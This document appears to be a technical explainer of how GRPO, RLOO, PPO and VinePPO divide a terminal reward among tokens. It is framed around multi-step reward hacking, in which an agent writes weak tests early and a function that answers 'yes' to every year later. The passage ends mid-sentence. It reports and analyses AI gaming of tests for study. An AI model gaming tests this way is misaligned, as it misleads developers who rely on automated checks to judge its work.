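# How GRPO, RLOO, PPO and VinePPO credit early tokens, and what this means for reward hacks that need preparation

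## Final rewards, advantages and reward hacks that need preparation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calls reinforcement learning a standard stage in training coding agents.

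The model often receives only one score, at the end of an episode, which is everything it writes and does on one task, from the prompt to the final reward. An episode can run to more than a hundred thousand tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes), so the algorithm needs a rule for dividing the score among them. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) give every token in the episode the same share, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) and its variant VinePPO estimate a separate share for each token. The rule affects how well a model learns long tasks. It may also affect how easily the model learns to cheat on them, since some forms of cheating depend on an early move that earns no reward until much later.

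### A response as a series of actions

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, which is a series of states, actions and rewards. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The model, called the policy and written $\pi$, gives each possible next token a probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Once a token is chosen, the next state involves no randomness, because it is the current text with that token added. When the model writes a special end token, the episode stops and the model receives the reward $R$. Every earlier token has a reward of zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximize the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$.

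A terminal reward like this is a single number given after the last action, and it can be all-or-nothing or graded. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), the environment runs the tests on the final state of the machine and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of required checks that the agent's work satisfies, so 3 out of 12 gives 0.25, but the reward is 0 if the agent has broken something that used to work.

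A coding agent complicates this somewhat because it does not write all of the text. In each turn, the agent writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output is added to the text on which the next command depends. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* that the true state includes files and running processes that the agent cannot see directly; it has only the history of its commands and their outputs. We can treat that history as the state here. Mehta and colleagues train only on the tokens the model wrote, since it did not choose the outputs.

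### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

Suppose one could freeze an episode at some point, let the current model finish it thousands of times over, and average the final rewards. That average is the value of the state. Fixing the next token as well, and then averaging in the same way, gives the value of taking that action in that state. The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

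*TPPO* (2026), a proposal for improving PPO's value estimates, describes the advantage as how much better a token is than the policy's average choice in that state. If 50% of all continuations from some point pass the tests, and 60% pass once the model has written a particular token there, that token has an advantage of 0.1. A token that the model was nearly certain to write therefore has an advantage near zero, however useful it is, because continuations with that token make up nearly all of the average.

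In a plain text response, each token fully determines the next state, so $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the value of that next state (or $R$, for the last token). Each token's advantage is therefore the change in value it produces, and the advantages sum to $R - V(s_0)$. If the model solves a problem half the time, the advantages in a successful response sum to exactly 0.5, whatever its length. In an agent's episode, the computer's outputs can also raise or lower the value, and those changes count toward $R - V(s_0)$ but aren't part of any token's advantage.

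The policy gradient is the rule that turns advantages into learning:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Shifting the model's parameters in the direction of the factor $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes token $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. A positive advantage shifts them in this direction and a negative one in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to its size. The update for an episode is the sum of these shifts over all its tokens.

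Nobody can observe the true advantage, so every practical method puts something else in its place. The crudest substitute is the reward $R$ itself, the same for every token. Han and Hu show that the average gradient comes out right even so, provided the episodes come from the model in its current form. One can then subtract a baseline $b$, a reference score such as the average reward on that prompt, and use $R - b$. The subtraction leaves the average untouched because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. Pushing some of them up must push others down, and the pushes cancel:

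$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the whole response. Multiplying zero by $b$ still gives zero, as long as $b$ does not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts.

A baseline changes the noise in the updates but leaves their average the same. Suppose a model passes a task nine times in ten. With no baseline, every success raises the probability of its tokens with weight 1, and failures have no effect. With a baseline of 0.9, a success gets a weight of 0.1 and a failure gets −0.9, so each success changes the model only slightly and each failure changes it much more. Two methods with the same average update can therefore treat a given token in a given episode very differently, which matters because a training run has a limited number of episodes.

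### The credit assignment problem

An agent fixing a fault in a large program might read files, search, form a theory, edit the code, run it and revise its edits before submitting its work. The tests then run and return a reward of 1. Working out which actions earned that reward is the credit assignment problem. Golubev and colleagues list it among the main difficulties in training such agents, because the reward typically comes only at the end of a long series of actions.

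Episodes have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites a setup on SWE-bench (a benchmark of real software issues) in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A school-level maths problem takes a few hundred tokens in a single turn. The coding agent in *SWE-agent* (2024) needed about 15 turns on average for the SWE-bench tasks it solved. Recent training runs allow far more turns. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops an episode at 100 turns, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows 200. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information regardless of episode length, so it provides less information about any one action as episodes get longer.

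Misplaced credit can reinforce mistakes and destabilize training. Liu and colleagues describe agents that sometimes write a malformed command, get a hint from the surrounding software, and try again. If the episode ends in success, the malformed turn shares in the reward, so training reinforces the mistake. In one of their runs without a penalty for such turns, reward climbed to about 70% on a small set of tasks and later collapsed, though other faults in the setup also contributed to the instability.

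The opposite error, giving too little credit to an action that mattered, is harder to spot. Zhang gives the example of an agent that looks up information at turn 5, apparently to no purpose, and needs it at turn 25. A rule that rewarded only the actions near the end would give the lookup no credit.

### Reward hacks in one step and in several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as an agent achieving high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. This can happen when the score differs from what the designer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes unit tests among such scores because they are objective but narrow. It is hard for developers to make up for the tests' limits by reading the code. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) observes that coding agents now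 produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests to do nearly all the checking.

Many reward hacks need no preparation. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 training tasks from public collections and found 5,351, about 30%, on which a plausible but wrong fix still earned full reward. An agent can get that reward just by submitting the wrong fix.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish such cases from multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high total reward. At least two of the steps must be "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that reward. They count a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. For a coding agent, a step is therefore roughly a turn, which may contain hundreds of tokens.

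The example used throughout is adapted from one of their test environments. An agent must write a function that tells whether a given year is a leap year. It must also write the tests, and at the end of the episode it earns 1 if its function passes them. Early on it writes tests for 2004, 2008 and 2012, which are all correct and all have the answer "yes". Much later it writes a function that answers "yes" to every year. Writing the weak tests is the setup move, an early action that earns nothing by itself. Writing the function is the exploit move, which uses the setup to collect the reward. The function would have failed thorough tests, and the weak tests would have earned nothing without a function that passed them. The original environment also gave the test-writing step its own reward, from 0 to 1, for valid and correct tests. The example uses only a final reward to isolate the question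 of credit.

The example assumes that the agent's own tests count towards its score, which good practice avoids. Mehta and colleagues, for instance, grade the requested behaviour with tests that the agent never sees. But agents do sometimes explore or change their surroundings first and benefit only later. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent trajectories, 314 of which contained reward hacking. Reconnaissance began early, but the median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, after a stretch of legitimate work. On the very long coding tasks of *SWE-Marathon* (2026), several attempted exploits took 30 steps or more, although none of the exploits in that study earned any reward. Both studies evaluated agents, so they show that this behaviour occurs but not what kind of training produced it.

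### The question for a training method

Suppose the agent wrote the weak tests at turn 5 and the hollow function at turn 50 of one episode, and received a reward of 1. How much does the resulting update raise the probability of writing weak tests at turn 5?

The true advantage of writing weak tests at turn 5 depends on how much they raise the value, which depends on what the current model tends to do next. If the model usually follows weak tests with a hollow function, and would often have failed proper tests, the value rises sharply at turn 5 and writing the weak tests should get much of the credit. If the model nearly always goes on to write a correct function anyway, the weak tests hardly change its chance of success and should get very little. A real training method has no access to the true values or advantages. It has to calculate the credit for turn 5 from the final reward, perhaps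 along with other episodes on the same prompt or an estimate of the value at each point.

The same difficulty arises with desirable preparation. A careful programmer who receives a bug report will often start by writing a short script that reproduces the bug. The script receives no reward and isn't checked by the final tests, but it makes a correct fix more likely. Mehta and colleagues compared their model before and after training on tasks that only the trained version solved. The untrained model tended to test cases its code already handled, while the trained model derived its tests from the stated requirement and produced its own reference results when the task supplied none. The reward did not directly depend on the quality of these tests. The training method was a relative of GRPO that gives a whole episode one advantage, so the comparison suggests that a terminal reward can teach a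 model to prepare. It cannot establish how general the change was, because it covers only tasks where training had helped.

The policy gradient treats the reproduction script and the weak tests alike. Both consist of early tokens that have no reward of their own but raise the expected final reward, and the formula has no term for whether the designer would approve. Other things being equal, a method that quickly reinforces the weak tests will also quickly reinforce the script, and a method that neglects early moves will neglect both. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their own remedy, which cuts the link between early actions and later rewards. An agent trained that way loses the incentive to prepare a hack, but may also miss good long-range strategies that its human overseers would not have thought of.

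## How REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO give every token the same credit

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO assign credit in the simplest way, by giving every token in an episode the same amount. A token in turn 5 gets as much credit as one in turn 50. The methods differ in the baseline they subtract from the reward and in how they scale the result, which affects how strongly one lucky episode changes the model.

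### REINFORCE with a single reward at the end

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, writes his update rule as

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $r - b$ is the reward minus a baseline, and $e$ identifies the parameters that produced the action. In current notation $e$ is $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$.

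Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the rule from the average reward $J(\theta)$. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of an episode $\tau$. The gradient of the average reward is $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla p(\tau)$, a sum over every possible episode, which nobody can compute. But $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and substituting this gives an average that one can estimate by sampling episodes from the model:

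$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\right].$$

Since $p(\tau)$ is a product of probabilities, its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token and, in an agent's episode, one for each output of the computer. The computer's outputs don't depend on the model's parameters once the commands are fixed, so their terms have zero gradient. What remains is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

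in which the same $R$ multiplies every token.

A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so it seems wrong to credit it with them. Shen and colleagues show that one can drop those earlier rewards without changing the average update. Each token then gets its return, the sum of the rewards from that point on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k.$$

This helps when rewards arrive throughout an episode. When the only reward is terminal, every earlier reward is zero, so dropping them changes nothing. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is also 1, then $G_t = R$ at every token.

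A $\gamma$ below 1 would reduce the credit of early tokens. Even at 0.9999, a token written 50,000 tokens before the end would receive 0.7% of the final reward. Lambert notes that nearly all implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback set $\gamma$ to 1, because the reward is for the whole response and there is no principled reason to discount its early tokens. He thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions with different long-term consequences. Discounting would then reduce the credit for weak tests at turn 5, but also for a useful reproduction script.

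### Baselines from a group of episodes

One cheap baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, but it ignores the fact that some prompts are harder than others. RLOO samples a group of $G$ episodes from the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the rest:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

Because the baseline leaves out the episode's own reward, it is independent of the response it adjusts and so doesn't change the average update. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this 2019 estimator to training language models on human preferences. It treats the whole response as a single action. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this gives each token the same advantage.

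*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO. Its advantage for every token in episode $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $\text{mean}(R)$ and $\text{std}(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards. The mean here includes the episode's own reward, but this hardly matters. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$ is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage, and changing the step size can compensate for that constant. The main difference from RLOO is the division by the standard deviation.

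### One success in eight

Suppose eight episodes start from the same prompt. One succeeds and gets a reward of 1, and the other seven fail and get 0. Under RLOO, the success has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of $+1$, while each failure has a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of $-0.14$. Under GRPO, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8 \approx 0.33$, so the success has an advantage of $0.875/0.33 \approx +2.65$ and each failure has an advantage of $-0.125/0.33 \approx -0.38$. The table gives the same calculation for other groups of eight.

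| Successes in the group | RLOO, each success | RLOO, each failure | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.57 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.14 | −1.00 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLOO, a lone success gets 1.75 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. Under GRPO it gets 2.65 times, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which amplifies rare successes and rare failures.

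*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as giving most weight to prompts that are almost decided and very little to contested ones. That is right about single episodes but misleading about the group as a whole. Bay and Yearick show that when $k$ of $G$ episodes succeed, the group's entire GRPO update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

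where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions that would make the successes and the failures more probable. The factor $\sigma$ is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split, so the contested prompt still has the larger multiplier. Without the division the factor would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.11 against 0.25. The division narrows the gap without reversing it.

Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show the direction of the effect.

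A hack that needs preparation will probably be rare at first, since the model has to both prepare the hack and carry it out in one episode. If it occurs in 1% of episodes, a group of eight contains at least one about 8% of the time. If the other seven episodes all fail, GRPO gives every token of the hack an advantage of 2.65. If six of the seven succeed honestly, the advantage is 0.38, and if all seven do, it is zero. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare hack most strongly on tasks the model can't otherwise pass.

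A group whose episodes all get the same reward produces no update, because every reward equals the mean. If each episode succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ episodes has equal outcomes with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with success rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would produce none. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples replacements. Once a model hacks a task in all eight episodes, the reward on that task neither reinforces nor discourages the hack.

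### The uniform-credit theorem

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that with a reward only at the end and $\gamma = 1$, every token in episode $i$ has the same advantage, $A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$. This follows because the return, $R_i$, and the baseline, $\text{mean}(R)$, are both the same at every position. The episode's contribution to the update is therefore the sum of $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over its tokens, scaled by a single number.

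They attribute this to the terminal reward, but the proof also depends on the shared baseline. PPO can use the same terminal reward and still give tokens different advantages, because its critic supplies a different baseline at each token. The theorem also omits several parts of GRPO as used in practice. Dividing by the standard deviation or by episode length would scale every token in an episode by the same factor, so their credit would stay equal. Clipping would not preserve this equality, because it can zero the gradient for individual tokens.

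The true advantages are very different. Suppose the starting value in the group of eight is 0.125. In the successful episode, all the changes in value, including those from the computer's outputs, then sum to 0.875. The theorem's advantage gives that full 0.875 to every token. If earlier moves have already raised the value to 0.9 by turn 45, everything after that can add only 0.1 in total, yet each later token still gets 0.875. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the same mismatch in mathematical reasoning, where decisive steps and text largely determined by the preceding words receive identical credit across thousands of tokens.

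Mishra and colleagues call GRPO inherently a single-turn method. At later turns it subtracts the value of the prompt when it should subtract the value of the current state, and they describe the difference as a bias. This difference makes the credit for individual tokens wrong, but it depends only on what happened before the action, so it acts like another baseline and the errors cancel in the average update.

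Their claim about sparsity concerns how many episodes carry a useful signal. The fraction with an advantage larger than $\epsilon$ in size is at most

$$\frac{(G-1)\,\sigma_r^2}{G\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the reward on that prompt. As the model comes to pass or fail a prompt almost every time, this limit falls towards zero. The result assumes independent episodes and no division by the standard deviation. With the division, the advantages in any mixed group have a mean square of exactly 1, so individual advantages don't fade away in the same fashion. Instead, mixed groups become rarer.

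The evidence for "rank collapse" comes from an experiment in which Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with groups of two, four and eight and three random seeds. Every 50 steps they stacked the gradient from each episode into a matrix and computed its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of its weight. It stayed near 2 for all group sizes. This is more interesting for groups of eight, where the maximum is 7, than for groups of two, where the maximum is 2.

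The cause of the low rank is less clear. According to the abstract, the rank is low because a group's advantages sum to zero, but that constraint alone still permits a rank of 7. The body of the paper offers only the hypothesis that episodes from the same prompt have similar gradients. The experiment also included no comparison with PPO, so it can't show that uniform credit is the cause.

### Why these methods replaced PPO in much of 2024 and 2025

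PPO needs a critic, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as typically another model about as large as the one in training. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO can hold up to four models in memory at once: the model in training, a fixed reference copy, the critic and a reward model that scores responses. GRPO and RLOO replace the critic with several episodes per prompt, which are easy to score when a program checks the answers.

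A critic is also hard to train, while averaging a few rewards is much simpler. *DeepSeekMath* points out that it may be difficult to learn an accurate value at every token when only the last token gets a reward, and Lambert writes that researchers have not established best practices for building a critic from a language model.

The simpler methods also did well on short tasks. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO on summaries and dialogue, using GPT-4 to judge each method's responses against reference responses. On summaries, RLOO with four samples per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue with Llama-7B, RLOO won 64.1% and PPO won 32.0%, but PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens against RLOO's 60.6, so the PPO run may have been badly tuned. Their comparison of two simpler methods is a fairer test of per-token credit. REINFORCE with one moving-average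 baseline won 70.7% of comparisons on summaries, and a version with a learned baseline at each token won 70.4%.

They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noisy updates do less damage than in a model starting from scratch. *DeepSeekMath* also showed that GRPO raised accuracy on two math benchmarks, from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, and Shen and colleagues call it a turning point for this kind of training.

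This was good evidence about short responses. Ahmadian and colleagues used a context of 512 tokens, and *DeepSeekMath* capped its outputs at 1,024. The SWE-bench episodes of 131,000 tokens are more than a hundred times as long.

### How equal advantages still produce unequal updates

The advantage is only one factor in a token's update. GRPO's full objective, apart from an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, is

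$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in episode $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it.

How much a uniform advantage changes a token's probability depends on how likely the token already was. In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter model, the gradient for a choice made with probability $p$ is $1 - p$. If writing weak tests is such a choice and the model does it 5% of the time, an advantage of 2.65 pushes the parameter up by 2.51 times the step size. If the model does it 99% of the time, the push is only 0.03 times the step size. Uniform advantage therefore has little effect on near-certain tokens and mostly affects those where the model could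 easily have done something else, whether or not the choice contributed to the reward.

Clipping limits how far a token's probability can move before the model collects new episodes. When the advantage is positive, the gradient becomes zero once $\rho$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that started at 50% gets no further push above 60%, and one that started at 5% gets none above 6%. Lambert warns that this can hold back rare but important tokens, which could include a new setup move. But $\rho$ is 1 at the first gradient step on each batch, so clipping matters only when training reuses the batch. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, and Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping active less than 5% of the time in their PPO runs.

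For long episodes, dividing by $T_i$ can matter far more. Suppose the one success in the group of eight took 40,000 tokens, while each failure ended after 5,000. GRPO weights each token in the success by $2.65/40{,}000$, or about $6.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and each token in a failure by $-0.38/5{,}000$, or about $-7.6 \times 10^{-5}$. The success's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude, but each of its tokens gets a smaller weight than a token in a failure. If one failed episode also began with weak tests, it could lower their probability more than the success raises it.

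The same arithmetic favours quick hacks over slow ones. Suppose one episode earns the reward with a 5,000-token hack, and another in the same group earns it with a different hack that takes 40,000 tokens to prepare and carry out. Their advantages are equal, but each token of the quick hack gets eight times the weight. Honest solutions that need long preparation also get less weight per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this length bias and noticed its effect on failures: a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training can encourage rambling. Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. Its advantage is

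$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G),$$

and it replaces $T_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum length allowed. In the example above, each token in the success would then have seven times the weight of a token in a failure, whatever the lengths. Apart from clipping and a constant factor, this is RLOO.

An experiment compared Dr. GRPO with ordinary GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO curbed that growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on benchmarks, with similar accuracy. The experiment didn't involve agents or long preparation, so the benefit to early moves is an inference from the formula.

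Liu, Chen and colleagues also found length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the original PPO objective doesn't include it. The results of comparing GRPO with PPO on long episodes can therefore depend on how each program averages its tokens, as well as on whether it has a critic.

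## How learned critics and Monte Carlo rollouts give different tokens different credit

PPO and VinePPO estimate value at many points within an episode, so they can give different amounts of credit to weak tests at turn 5 and a hollow function at turn 50. PPO gets its estimates from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. VinePPO returns to a point in the episode, has the model continue from there several times, and averages the rewards, so it needs no critic.

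### How PPO trains its critic

Developers often start from a copy of the model they are training, or of a reward model, and swap its output layer for one that produces a single number at each token, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) describe in *VinePPO*. That number is the predicted value $V(s_t)$. Training then reduces the average squared error between the prediction and the return:

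$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(V(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\right].$$

Since $G_t$ is the final reward $R$ at every token, the critic's target is 1 at every token of a successful episode and 0 at every token of a failed one. The critic can still learn different values for different states, because similar states recur across many episodes. If 60% of the episodes that reach a certain kind of state succeed, predicting 0.6 there minimizes the squared error.

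### One-step errors and GAE

PPO turns these predictions into advantages with generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When the only reward comes at the end of the response and $\gamma = 1$, the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, except at the last token, where it is $R - V(s_T)$. If the critic were perfect, $\delta_t$ would equal the true advantage on average.

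Real critics make mistakes, and one way to rely on them less is to look further ahead. Adding up $k$ consecutive errors cancels the predictions in between and leaves $V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$, or $R - V(s_t)$ once the sum reaches the end of the episode. GAE takes a weighted average of these estimates for every $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step. With $\gamma = 1$ the average simplifies to

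$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is only the token's own error. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

For example, a critic might predict rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 just before each of the five tokens in a successful answer. The prediction rises by 0.4 after the second token, and the final reward of 1 is 0.4 higher than the last prediction. With $\lambda = 0$, the second and fifth tokens get 0.4 each and the others get zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the first two tokens get 0.8 each and the last three get 0.4 each. The first token now gets credit for the later gains, even though the critic's prediction didn't change when the model wrote it.

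So $\lambda = 1$ resembles GRPO without its scaling, except that the critic's prediction at each token replaces the group's mean. As *TPPO* points out, the advantages of neighbouring tokens then differ by exactly the change in that prediction.

Schulman and colleagues show that $\lambda = 1$ leaves the average update correct however bad the critic is, but makes it noisy. A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise and introduces a bias only if the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias the worse problem, because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, put this trade-off into a formula. If a batch contains $B$ episodes, the expected cosine between its update and the true gradient (1 means that they point the same way) is roughly

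$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ measures the noise in one episode's update, and $c$ is the cosine between the average update and the true gradient. An unbiased method has $c = 1$. Larger batches shrink the noise term, but they can't raise the result above $c$.

### How the final reward fades

Suppose the critic is uninformed and predicts the same value $b$ at every token. Every one-step error is then zero except the last, which is $R - b$, and a token's advantage is

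$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}(R - b).$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, a token 100 positions before the end gets 0.6% of the final error, and a token 200 positions before the end gets about 0.004%. If the weak tests come tens of thousands of tokens before the end, the final reward's weight at those tokens is effectively zero. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default to older tasks such as Atari games and simulated robots, where rewards arrive throughout the episode.

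A good critic can also credit the weak tests. If its prediction rises as soon as they appear in the text, the one-step error credits them whatever the value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a rise 20 tokens later counts toward their credit with a weight of only 0.36, and a rise that comes only with the hollow function, 45 turns later, has almost no weight. With a low $\lambda$, the credit for a setup move therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic can predict what the move will lead to.

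*TPPO* compared changes in a critic's predictions during mathematical reasoning with changes in the success rate of sampled continuations. The critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than guessing. In one response, a false claim lowered the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. A redesigned critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, was only slightly more accurate in a controlled comparison, at 52.7% against 50.7%.

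The critics in the VinePPO study looked well trained because they explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, but they were barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Predicting which episodes will succeed is evidently easier than identifying which step changed the chance of success.

### Critic pretraining and separate values of λ

Yuan and colleagues investigated why PPO failed when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems. The model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. They blamed two faults in the critic.

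One problem was that Yuan and colleagues had followed the common practice of starting the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score complete answers and gave lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore tended to rise as a response went on, regardless of the content, and this pushed the one-step errors upward. Since a token's advantage adds up the errors from that token onward, the earliest tokens received the most unearned credit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this drove the model towards short responses. An early setup move would have received the same unearned credit as the other tokens near the start.

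Their remedy was to pretrain the critic before PPO began. They held the model fixed, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the actual final rewards. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic learning the right range of values, and then more slowly as it learned which tokens were more promising. After 100 steps of PPO, the model scored 20.6% on AIME, a US mathematics competition, with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100, and 25.1% with 150.

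The other fault was in the critic's targets. PPO implementations commonly train the critic towards $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, which equals $R$ only when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a long response, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions. The final reward then has little weight in either the early tokens' advantages or the critic's targets for them, so the critic has trouble learning the accurate value predictions that could make up for the reward's small weight in the advantages.

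Decoupled GAE fixes this by using separate values of $\lambda$, for example 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the actor, which is the model in training. Yuan and colleagues argue that fitting a prediction tolerates noisy targets better than updating a policy does. With an 8,000-token context, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, and PPO with both remedies scored 41.9%. They also varied the actor's $\lambda$ with the critic's fixed at 1:

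| Actor's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

The good result at 0.95 is surprising, because the final reward directly reaches only the last couple of hundred tokens. Perhaps the pretrained critic gave earlier tokens useful credit, or perhaps crediting the end of each response well was enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

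Critic pretraining also seems to matter for agents. Hou, Li and colleagues found it essential in their method, SAO (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They described an untrained critic as a major bottleneck, and a follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), repeats that description.

### Making λ depend on length

The sum of GAE's weights, $1/(1-\lambda)$, is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead it looks. At $\lambda = 0.95$ that is 20 tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 100,000. *VAPO* (2025), a version of PPO from ByteDance, makes this reach proportional to the response's length $l$ by setting $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha l$, so that

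$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

The weight of the final error at the first token is then about

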